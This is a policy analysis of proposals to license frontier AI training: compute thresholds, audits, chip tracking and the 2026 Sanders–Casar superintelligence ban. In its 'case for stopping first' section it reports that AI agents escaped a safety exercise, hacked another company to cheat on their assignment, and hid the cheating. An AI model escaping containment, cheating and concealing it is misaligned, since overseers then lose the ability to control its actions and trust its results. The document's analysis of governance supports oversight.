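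That warning applies more to a license for deployment than to one for training. Under a training permit, a researcher could still publish the code for a large run and explain it to anyone. The researcher would need permission only to run it on thousands of chips, and conditions about theft or the total amount of computation have nothing to do with the model's output. A challenger could reply that refusing a permit suppresses everything the model would have produced. A refusal would be most vulnerable to this challenge if the agency based it on a forecast that the model would explain how to make a weapon, because the agency would then be objecting to content. No Supreme Court decision settles the matter. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) points out that even state laws that only require AI companies to disclose information may conflict with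 the First Amendment.

### The 2025 rewrite

The center published its second model bill, the Responsible AI Act, on April 29, 2025. According to the Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training and those who make narrow systems with limited uses. The spending threshold is much higher than the earlier bill's threshold for registration, which was 10^24 FLOP. Salvador put the cost of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP at more than $150 million in 2024. At that price, a 10^24 run would cost about $1.5 million, and $1 billion would pay for at most about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer can check both its budget and its computation before training starts, but falling prices would let an exempt company build steadily more capable models.

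The new bill centers on audits instead of scoring. Independent auditors would evaluate a frontier system and certify that it had enough safeguards against a catastrophe. A Frontier AI Administration would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before it issued a deployment permit. Companies already hire outside evaluators voluntarily, but those evaluators have little leverage and often get limited time with an early version of the model. Auditors under the bill could insist on better access because the company would need their report to get a permit.

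In its announcement, the Center for AI Policy mentions no permits for training, hardware or weights. Green-Lowe complains there that existing law lets companies deploy any model they like, however dangerous. Elsewhere, the center also describes the bill as giving the government power to block deployment. The requirement for permission to train, along with its rubric and its theory of how capabilities will develop, appears to be gone.

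Some controls would still apply during training. Large data centers would have to meet minimum standards for physical security and cybersecurity and check their customers' identities. The government would keep its emergency powers but would now compensate innocent parties, and expert staff would track AI trends. The bill does less about internal use, which would need a permit only if it legally counted as deployment.

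The center changed course mainly for political reasons. It wanted a bill that Republicans would find easier to support, so the new version relied more on private auditors and less on a large bureaucracy. In its meetings on Capitol Hill, compulsory audits had attracted interest, while talk of banning or pausing superintelligence research had drawn blank stares and quickly ended the conversation. There is no sign that the center had come to see forecasts as too unreliable a basis for licensing, though moving the decision to the finished model avoids that problem. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), which includes a cost estimate, still calls the bill ambitious by the standards of Congress and describes it as something like the minimum needed to protect humanity.

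The Center for AI Policy has since run out of funding and stopped most of its work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, similarly relies on outside checks, but it would license the organizations that do the checking. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), a federal official would oversee these independent verification organizations and issue their licenses, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use.

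## Licenses triggered by a fixed amount of compute

The Center for AI Policy's first bill used a compute threshold to decide which developers had to register, but left permit decisions to officials. Two other plans rely much more on numbers. Gladstone AI, a company that briefs US officials on AI, wrote a plan for the State Department that would require licenses for large training runs and ban the largest. ControlAI would require a license for every run above 10^25 FLOP. With fixed thresholds, developers know in advance which rules apply to them, but the compute needed to reach a given ability keeps falling.

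### Gladstone AI's tiers

The State Department commissioned Gladstone's plan in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The four-person company spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and AI company staff, and delivered the 247-page plan in February 2024. According to a disclaimer on the first page, its views are not the government's.

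In *Defense in Depth*, the plan's executive summary, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) ask Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration that could write rules and license both development and deployment. They treat this as a long-term step, at least four years away. Until then, the executive branch would impose safeguards and tighten controls on the supply of chips.

The plan works backwards from a delay. Harris and colleagues define an "AI breakout timeline" as the time someone would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best in existence. Their example rules aim for 18 months to match GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. A rough calculation gives a sense of the scale. One public estimate puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and 18 months is about 47 million seconds:

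2.1 × 10^25 ÷ (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second

About 900 of Nvidia's H100 chips could sustain that speed at the rate the European Commission assumes. Anyone with more chips and no supervision could match GPT-4 sooner. If better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-4 to a third, about 300 chips would be enough, and the agency would have to tighten its limits to preserve the delay.

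*On the Gladstone Report* (Mowshowitz, 2024) lists the plan's example thresholds for the upper three of its four tiers: 10^23 FLOP for the second, 10^24 for the third and 10^25 for the fourth. A second-tier model would move up to the third if it scored 70 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Companies at the frontier would need permission to train and deploy models above one limit, and training above a higher limit would be illegal. Mowshowitz took 10^25 as the start of the ban, which would have made training GPT-4 illegal, but TIME describes an example ban set just above GPT-4. The difference may arise because outsiders could only estimate GPT-4's training compute.

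To get a license, a company would have to meet safeguards for "responsible AI development and adoption" that officials would derive from their contingency planning. Mowshowitz expected these to cover how a company trains, monitors and deploys a model, and how it protects the weights. No safeguards would be enough to get a license in the banned tier. The agency could raise the limit after developers had sufficiently proven that the most advanced models were safe, and lower it if researchers found dangerous abilities in existing models. It could also use emergency powers to suspend licenses or halt development generally, and companies could sue for their losses if the emergency action turned out to be unjustified.

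Mowshowitz liked the structure but thought the numbers were far too low. He would start the licensed tier at 10^25 or, more realistically, 10^26, and the ban no lower than 10^27. A member of the Gladstone team replied under his post that the figures were examples of how to calculate a threshold and that any fixed recommendation would soon be out of date. That is a fair defense of the method, but the plan's burden on industry depends almost entirely on the figures. A ban starting at 10^25 would have blocked the next version of products already on sale, while one starting at 10^28 would have affected nobody in 2024. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt such a ban without some outside shock.

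### ControlAI's three licenses

ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path* aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, partly by banning training runs above 10^27 FLOP. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a policy brief for the United States, describes three licenses.

| License | Who needs it | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers planning a run above 10^25 FLOP | Submit detailed plans for reducing risks, including how to shut down a system that proves unacceptable |
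| Compute | Cloud companies and data centers above 10^17 FLOP per second | Track hardware and check customers' identities |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | Declare the purposes and sectors the model will serve |

The compute license would apply even to small sites. ControlAI's limit is 10^17 FLOP per second, which is the combined top speed of about 100 H100 chips and a thousandth of the capacity at which S. 5616 would have required data centers to report. A site just under the limit, running at half its top speed, would need more than six years to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP. A developer could therefore hardly avoid the training license by using a single unlicensed site, and would have to combine many of them or hide a larger one.

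The grounds for refusal come from four prohibitions. AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape its designated environment, or improve or develop other AI systems. Developers also must not build a system without a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities. The prohibitions apply even to models below the compute threshold, which protects against some of the threshold's errors. But a licensor would again have to rely on a forecast to refuse a run on these grounds.

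The ban on AI improving AI would also affect much current work. ControlAI explained under its announcement of *A Narrow Path* that the rule covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimization instead of human programming. A reader replied that this includes nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that frontier developers were already trying hard to automate large parts of their research. A licensor that enforced the rule strictly might have to refuse every leading company, whatever the size of its next run.

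A board of experts would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of dangerous models. ControlAI gives no formula for changing the 10^25 figure, so the board could lower it as algorithms improve or leave it unchanged. The version of *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* for other countries would let the regulator revoke the licenses of developers who break the prohibitions, delete their systems and pursue criminal charges against them.

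### How the same limit comes to miss the same ability

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute thresholds once looked attractive. For several years, developers made models more capable mainly by scaling up pre-training. That took scarce chips and energy, so regulators could see which companies were doing it. Scaling laws let regulators roughly predict what the next model could do, and only a few companies could afford to compete. Each of these advantages shrinks when developers find other ways to improve their models.

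Better algorithms are the oldest of those ways. Heim and Koessler expect them to weaken the link between any given threshold and risk, though perhaps gradually, and the pace matters a great deal. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper, so the computation needed for training has probably fallen more slowly. The forecast Salvador cites has the cost of training falling about 3.5-fold a year, also partly because of cheaper chips.

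Suppose giving a model a certain hacking ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and the licensing threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. The table shows how much compute the same ability would take at two assumed rates of progress.

| Years from now | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

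The compute needed to train a model that hacks as well as today's licensed one falls below the threshold after a little more than two years at the slower rate, or about 11 months at the faster rate. A developer could then train such a model without applying for a license. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would delay this by about two years at the slower rate and by less than one year at the faster rate.

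Reinforcement learning after pre-training can suddenly make a model much more capable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in California's SB 1047. A few months later the small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. A licensor could count reinforcement learning toward the total, as the European Commission does with fine-tuning, but this would not help if reinforcement learning produces more ability per operation than pre-training does.

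Extra computation at the time of use is even harder for a license to cover, because it comes after the training run. A model often does better when it has longer to reason or several attempts at a problem. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes one such technique that raised Qwen3-4B, a very small model, to the level of o3-mini in its high-effort mode. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Computation at the time of use can replace training compute only within limits, but it can narrow the gap between a model that needed a license and one that did not.

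Users can also connect a model to tools or give it specialized data. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training would have. They also describe a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in 2025. A license for the training run could limit who gets access to the model, but the licensor could not have assessed a system that someone else built later.

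Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer benefit from a large run without carrying one out. *Keep the Future Human* would close this gap by adding the stronger model's training computation to the new model's total. If a developer used 10^24 FLOP to distill a model that had taken 10^26, the total would be 1.01 × 10^26. The rule makes sense for a company distilling its own models, but an outsider may not know how much computation went into a competitor's model, or even which model wrote the text in its training data. Applied strictly, the rule could add a frontier model's computation to the total for a student's small project because a few training examples came from a chatbot.

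A developer could also stay under the threshold by splitting its training into several runs. It might train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, save it, and later train it with another 9 × 10^24. Aguirre's rule would count both runs, because it includes the original training of any model that a developer fine-tunes. But it does not count trial models that the developer discards, so a company could do ten runs just under the limit and keep the best model. Counting discarded models would close that loophole, but it would also penalize developers for experimenting carefully.

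A rule that applies before training also needs a starting point. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count computation twice when a failed run restarts from a checkpoint, and whether to count computation spent on a new technique that brought no benefit. They also ask what happens if future models keep learning while people use them. Such a model might cross the threshold months after its release, leaving the developer no obvious moment to apply for a license. Today's language models mostly do not learn this way.

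A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many would be ordinary by then, and reviewing them would take far more work than Belfield expects. A smaller model with a dangerous specialty, however, might need no approval.

These weaknesses most reduce a threshold's coverage of developers who follow the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the most powerful models of the next few years to pass whatever limits legislators choose today. A threshold could therefore still catch the first model with a dangerous new ability but miss later models that match it with less compute. That fits Gladstone's aim of gaining time better than ControlAI's aim of preventing superintelligence for 20 years. TIME quotes the Gladstone plan as acknowledging that better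 algorithms might eventually make it "impractical" to control advanced AI through computation. The plan suggests that the agency could block the publication of research that makes algorithms more efficient, but concedes that this could harm American companies and prove unworkable.

### Moving the limit and adding tests

The simplest response is to let officials change the threshold. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* agrees that thresholds will probably need updating, and argues that imperfect cutoffs work well enough in other areas of policy.

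Anderljung and colleagues would lower the limit over time, while Belfield expects it to rise, and the hacking example supports both. After two years, most models trained with 10^25 FLOP might be harmless, but the few that specialize in hacking would not be, and a single compute limit cannot distinguish between them. Lowering the limit is also politically harder than raising it, because companies that planned to train without permission would suddenly need it. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post doubted that governments would ever reduce a threshold and concluded that they should start with a very low one. Another predicted that a legal limit on computation would push researchers to use it more efficiently, which would speed up the threshold's decline.

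Lowering the threshold also can't stop the training of models that developers have already trained. The licensor could require permission to keep or use those models' weights, but then it would be licensing possession rather than training. If the weights are public, the licensor might not know who has them.

Capability tests can identify some models that a compute threshold misses. Gladstone's threshold of 70 percent on MMLU is an early example, though many smaller models have since passed it, and a general exam barely measures skill in hacking or biology. ControlAI would combine compute thresholds with benchmarks of general intelligence. Testing checkpoints during training could bring an unlicensed run under the licensing system once the model showed a listed ability, as the Center for AI Policy's monthly tests were meant to do.

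The US government's voluntary framework of 2026 seems to rely on capability alone. The Center for American Progress says the framework covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models." This definition keeps pace with the technology, but it is hard to apply before training, as is the Center for AI Policy's high tier. It also stops covering a model once the leading models surpass it, even if that model's abilities are still dangerous.

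For these reasons, supporters of compute thresholds mostly defend them as the first filter that Heim and Koessler recommended. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls them one of the best options currently available for that purpose, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) stresses that they are an easy, though imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. This defense works well for a duty to notify, where a mistake means some paperwork for the developer, but less well for a license requirement, where a mistake can delay a harmless run for months or let a dangerous one begin.

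### Covering the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a trigger based on yearly spending, which would avoid counting operations for each model. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Once covered, a firm would be treated the same whether its next advance came from a huge pre-training run, a small reasoning model or more computation at the time of use. For example, OpenAI would have been covered when it released o1-mini, regardless of how much computation that model took.

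Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that the first rules should produce evidence, because experts disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them. They say a regulator that supervises the whole company can learn about its security, its unpublished algorithms and its experiments, including those that never become a product. It would learn much less from licensing a single run.

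The FRONTIER Act, a related proposal before Congress, would sort developers into tiers. According to Rep. Trahan's office, developers in each higher tier would also have to meet the requirements of the tiers below. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders against a frontier developer to address an imminent catastrophic risk.

Like compute, spending is a proxy, and it has some of the same faults. As costs fall, a company can build what once cost a billion dollars while staying under a spending limit, and a firm that distills other companies' models may never reach the limit. A company could also divide its research among several legal entities, so the law would have to count affiliated firms together. Supervising a company does not determine whether it may begin a particular run, so a licensing law might still need a separate application for very large runs.

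Goemans and colleagues want rules for companies, cloud services and AI agents to add to the rules for models, not replace them, because they expect the model itself to still matter. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would have to follow such rules, and they acknowledge that some of the practical and legal obstacles may be impossible to overcome. Their argument supports a license that continues after training, since some of what makes a system dangerous may be added after training ends.

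### Finding a run that nobody declared

A licensor cannot rely on developers to report themselves. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes this point about existing laws under which companies document their own systems, and recommends audit trails that are hard to falsify, checks built into hardware and protection for whistleblowers. For a training license, the most useful sources of evidence would be cloud companies, chip records and inspections.

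Cloud companies know who rents their machines and for how long. If a customer reserved 5,000 advanced chips for three months, the cloud company could report the order without seeing the customer's code. A developer might divide its order among several providers under different names, so the licensor would need to combine their reports and the providers would need to check who really controls each account. A developer with its own data center would have no outside provider to report it, which is one reason for ControlAI's proposal to license data centers as well.

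Chip records could cover those private sites. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that tracking new chips is feasible because few companies make them. TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. An authority could register each chip at the factory and follow it to an approved data center. Gladstone also suggested requiring exported chips to have built-in technology that shows whether they are being used in a large training run.

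Chips already in use are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities housing only 15 percent of the total. Epoch was looking for large sites with good public records, so an intelligence agency could do better. Even so, the paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

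Inspectors could then visit the sites that the records reveal. They could measure power use and network traffic, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun parts of a declared workload to see whether the results match. In the worst case, they could have the site switched off. According to the paper, this approach is technically sufficient for chips that the authorities already control, though the paper leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

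Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Smaller ones may look like any other building. At half their top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach ControlAI's licensing threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days, and 1,000 would reach it in about eight months. A developer could therefore cross the threshold in secret at a site drawing a tenth of the power that satellites can reliably detect. Reaching 10^27 FLOP, where *A Narrow Path* would ban training altogether, would take about 64,000 chips running for a year, which would be much harder to hide.

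Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms makes this problem worse. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that detecting hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls, because the sites get smaller and more buildings could contain one. Its analysis covers only specialized AI chips, so a developer using large numbers of consumer graphics cards would need a separate check. A developer that adds computation when the model is used, rather than during training, might never carry out a large training run.

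A national licensor would have the least control over training runs abroad. It could require domestic cloud companies to report foreign customers and chip exporters to demand oversight, but it could not inspect a foreign data center without the host country's consent. Allen asked whether a US ban on publishing the weights of large models would send open-source developers to Europe. Gladstone wanted an international agency to verify compliance and a group of allied countries to control the supply chain, but warned that too much regulation could strengthen foreign chipmakers. If buyers moved to those suppliers, the licensor would lose its influence over the chips and its records of where they went.

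## The 2026 bill to pause advanced AI until a regulator can review it

ControlAI's threshold of 10^25 FLOP also appears in a bill before Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bill would immediately pause work on the largest models while the government set up a department to regulate them. It would also permanently ban superintelligence and less capable systems with any of several listed abilities.

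| Part of the bill | What it covers | How long it lasts | What a developer must know before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | Until the new department has staff and rules | The planned amount of computation |
| Charter and approval | Companies that build or sell advanced AI, and the release of each advanced system | From the end of the pause | Whatever the department's rules require |
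| Ban | Superintelligence and systems with a "precursor" trait | Permanently | What the finished system will be able to do |

### A pause without an end date

The sponsors' section-by-section summary sets the 10^25 figure, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). By one public estimate, training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in early 2023, took about twice that much computation. The pause would stop companies from training a similar model, so it would affect many developers who are well behind the frontier. But developers could tell from their computing plans whether the pause applied to them, and officials would not have to predict what a model might do.

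It is harder to tell when the pause would end. Stan reports that it would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, adds that the department must have procedures for reviewing models. The Stanford researchers expected this kind of work to take months or years, and a cabinet department also needs a Senate-confirmed secretary and money from Congress. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by declaring the department fully staffed with a few hundred people. AI companies would have good reason to help the department get started and to press it to issue weak rules quickly.

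The pause could also prevent developers from fixing dangerous flaws in models already in use. Developers often fix such flaws by training the model further, and every current frontier model counts as advanced under the 10^25 definition. Congress could exempt safety fixes, but someone would have to decide which changes qualified, because the same methods can make a model more capable.

### A charter for the company, approval for the release

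After the pause, according to Stan, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that each advanced system would also need federal approval before deployment.

The charter amounts to a company-level training license, since no company could build an advanced model without one. It resembles the bank-style license in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Individual models are reviewed at deployment, so a company with a charter might be able to start a much larger run without applying again. The department could close that gap through its own rules. Sanders and Casar want its review procedures to ensure that both development and deployment are safe.

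Their summary leaves the department to decide what an applicant must show. At a minimum, the applicant would have to satisfy the department that the model had none of the banned traits. An advisory board of AI experts would give the department independent technical advice. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of those capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. To monitor a model during training, the department's staff would need to test checkpoints and would probably need physical or remote access to the developer's data centers.

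### What the ban covers

By Stan's account, a system would count as superintelligence under the bill if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The sponsors' early summary set a lower bar, under which systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks would have been illegal. The newer definition still doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with, and a model can easily beat the average adult at a task while losing to a specialist.

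The ban on precursors goes much further. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Stan mentions a system's ability to change its own functions, which the section-by-section summary treats as a warning sign. The sponsors' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), says the ban would also cover systems that can subvert shutdown commands.

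The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of these traits, according to Reason. Deployment includes use inside the developer's own company, which S. 5616 did not cover. The word "possess" would cover someone who downloads a model's weights, and "fund" would cover investors, who usually know less about a planned model than its developer does. Nothing in the wording that Reason quotes limits the trait ban to models above 10^25 FLOP, so a small model that is good at hacking would be illegal too. This avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, but the developer of such a model might not know that the law applied.

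### When a developer predicts wrongly

Before starting a training run, a developer would have to predict whether the model will have a banned trait. If the six listed traits are only examples, the developer would also have to predict whether some other ability "could lead to" superintelligence, which would mean guessing about systems nobody has designed yet.

Individuals who guess wrong could face up to 20 years in prison, though Cappelletti notes that this maximum applies only in some cases. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial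 and unjustifiable risk.

A developer that forecast carefully and was still surprised by the result would have a good defense for the training it had already done. That defense would weaken as soon as the developer found the trait in a checkpoint, because it would then know that it possessed a banned system. It could delete the weights or try to remove the trait. The sponsors seem to expect some removals, since they want the department to supervise them, but a developer would need legal protection during the work. A short grace period for anyone who reported the trait and stopped using the model would provide that protection. It would also give developers a reason to test thoroughly, which they might otherwise avoid for fear of what they might find.

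The recklessness standard could also discourage forecasting. If a company's scientists estimate a 15 percent chance that its next model will be able to hack into protected computers, and the model turns out to be able to, prosecutors could use the estimate to prove that the company knew about the risk. A competitor that never made an estimate could more plausibly say that it was unaware. The department could prevent this by making forecasts a condition of the charter. A developer could also cancel a harmless run because its forecast was too high, and nobody would find out that the forecast was wrong.

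The trait concerning AI research is especially hard to assess in advance. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development. Such evidence comes from watching a company work with its models over many months. Under the bill, a developer could not legally collect it for a new model that had the trait, because using the model internally would already count as deployment.

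Testing a checkpoint would give an earlier answer. The test could, for instance, be a research project that would take a person a week. But officials would still have to decide what score counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and a model that does well on short projects may not speed up a whole laboratory.

### Are today's models already illegal?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies are now developing. Its best evidence is the sponsors' September press release, which said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether the speedup METR found is large enough to count, but notes that the word "automate" is not qualified by degree.

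The argument about research is weaker than it may appear, because the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research and development, which could mean the whole process or any part of it. Models that write code and run experiments automate parts of it, while people may still choose the projects and judge the results. A court could read the ban as covering only automation of the whole process, and it would give the law's wording more weight than a press release. Congress could make that reading explicit by writing "the entire process" into the bill. Under the broader reading, the ban would cover the kind of automation that Ball and Ramakrishnan reported frontier developers were already pursuing in 2025.

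Reason's case is stronger on hacking. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. A model that has done this displays the trait on any ordinary reading, so at least some existing systems would probably be illegal as soon as the ban took effect. This argument doesn't require any current model to meet the separate definition of superintelligence.

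A company planning a model more capable than one that already hacks into computers could hardly claim not to have foreseen the risk. Unless it could show in advance that training would not give the new model that ability, it would still have to wait after the pause ended. For the leading companies, the permanent ban might matter more than any of the department's rules.

A developer could train its model to refuse hacking requests, which would hide the trait in ordinary use. But the model would often still have the ability, and someone with the weights could undo the refusals with a little fine-tuning. The sponsors' early definition of superintelligence addresses this problem by including systems that people can "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. The trait ban would need similar language to cover models that only appear to comply.

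Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. But governments restrict explosives and dangerous pathogens on the same basis, and all advance licensing does so to some extent. The vagueness of the traits is more concerning, because people who could be imprisoned for violating the bill need to know what it forbids.

### The case for stopping first

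Sanders argues that companies are losing control of their technology and that their executives admit it. His main example is an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. According to his office, more than 1,000 AI agents found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents escaped during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating.

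The incident shows that testing can itself be dangerous, which is another reason to act before a model is released, but it less clearly justifies a ban. A licensing agency could instead require stronger isolation and constant monitoring of test environments, and inspectors could check both before a run began. Sanders would reply that OpenAI's own precautions failed.

His office also argues that the bill would hold companies to their promises. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if its safeguards could not keep up, and OpenAI and Meta said in 2025 that they would stop development in similar circumstances. Sanders and Casar believe none of the three has done enough to honor these commitments. Each company decides for itself whether it has reached that point, and would lose ground to competitors if it stopped alone. A legal pause would remove that disadvantage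 within the United States.

Some people who build these systems support the bill. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out either very well or very badly, and objected to taking that gamble. Another supporter, Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and spoke only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The list of signatories does not show how many of their colleagues agree.

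Gary Marcus, who asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023, still wants one. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, until people understand regulation and alignment much better. He opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral. The bill partly addresses the objection to unilateral action by directing the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence elsewhere. But the American ban would not depend on those agreements, so foreign developers could continue in the meantime.

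### After the November elections

Cappelletti wrote in September that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and that President Trump had resisted recent calls for more oversight, including some from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Like S. 2938, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

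In an interview released on November 11, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" in the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thought the bill might attract some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

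A narrower bill could avoid much of the forecasting problem by banning an activity instead of an ability. Inspectors could check how a company uses its models, such as whether AI agents choose and run experiments without human approval, and the company would not have to predict its next model's abilities. The drafters would still have to distinguish forbidden self-improvement from the routine use of AI to write code. Such a law would not be a licensing system, because a company that kept people in charge of its research could train a model of any size without permission.

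Other federal proposals from 2026 also leave companies free to start a training run. The FRONTIER Act relies on licensed outside organizations to check developers, and a Senate draft would let the government block releases. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* takes a similar approach to the FRONTIER Act and defines "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A standard based on mitigation would let a developer keep a model with dangerous abilities if its safeguards were good enough, whereas the Sanders–Casar ban would make any system with a listed trait illegal regardless of its safeguards.

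## How well past training runs could have been forecast

The Sanders–Casar bill would punish developers who recklessly misjudge what their next model can do, and Salvador's procedure would have officials check such predictions before training starts. OpenAI and Meta have published predictions about large models along with the results, and other researchers have studied how often the same methods work. Developers can predict a large model's average error closely and some of its test scores fairly well. There is much weaker evidence that they can predict new abilities, gains from reinforcement learning or how a model will behave.

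### Fitting a curve to small runs

A forecast usually starts with small models. Engineers train several of them with the same methods and similar data, measure each one's error and fit a curve. The error, called loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. A common formula is:

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

Here C is the training computation and L(C) is the loss. The constant c is the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss, a × C^(−b), shrinks as computation grows, at a rate set by b. If b is 0.1, each tenfold increase in computation reduces this remaining loss by about a fifth.

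A licensor who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer needs more than a loss figure, so the developer fits a second curve that converts loss into a test score. This curve is often S-shaped, with scores near zero for weak models, a steep climb over a narrow range of loss, and a plateau near 100 percent.

Here is an invented example. A developer does three small runs and plans one that is 10,000 times larger than the biggest of them. Two error curves fit the small runs almost equally well:

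Curve A: L = 1.5 × C^(−0.097) + 1.0

Curve B: L = 1.3 × C^(−0.114) + 1.2

Suppose the score curve for a hacking test is 100 ÷ (1 + e^((L − 1.43) ÷ 0.03)).

| Training computation (smallest run = 1) | Loss on curve A | Loss on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 100 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| 1,000,000 (planned run) | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| **Predicted score for the planned run** | **78 percent** | **21 percent** |

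The curves' loss predictions differ by 0.01 at the largest of the small runs and by 0.08, or about 5 percent, at the planned run. A 5 percent gap is small for a loss forecast, but it leaves the developer unable to say whether the model will pass or fail most of the hacking test. On a very easy test, both curves would predict nearly full marks, so the mistake would not matter.

The example also assumes that the developer knows the score curve. All three small models would score practically zero on this test, so a real developer would need results from larger models to find where the steep part begins.

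### What OpenAI and Meta predicted

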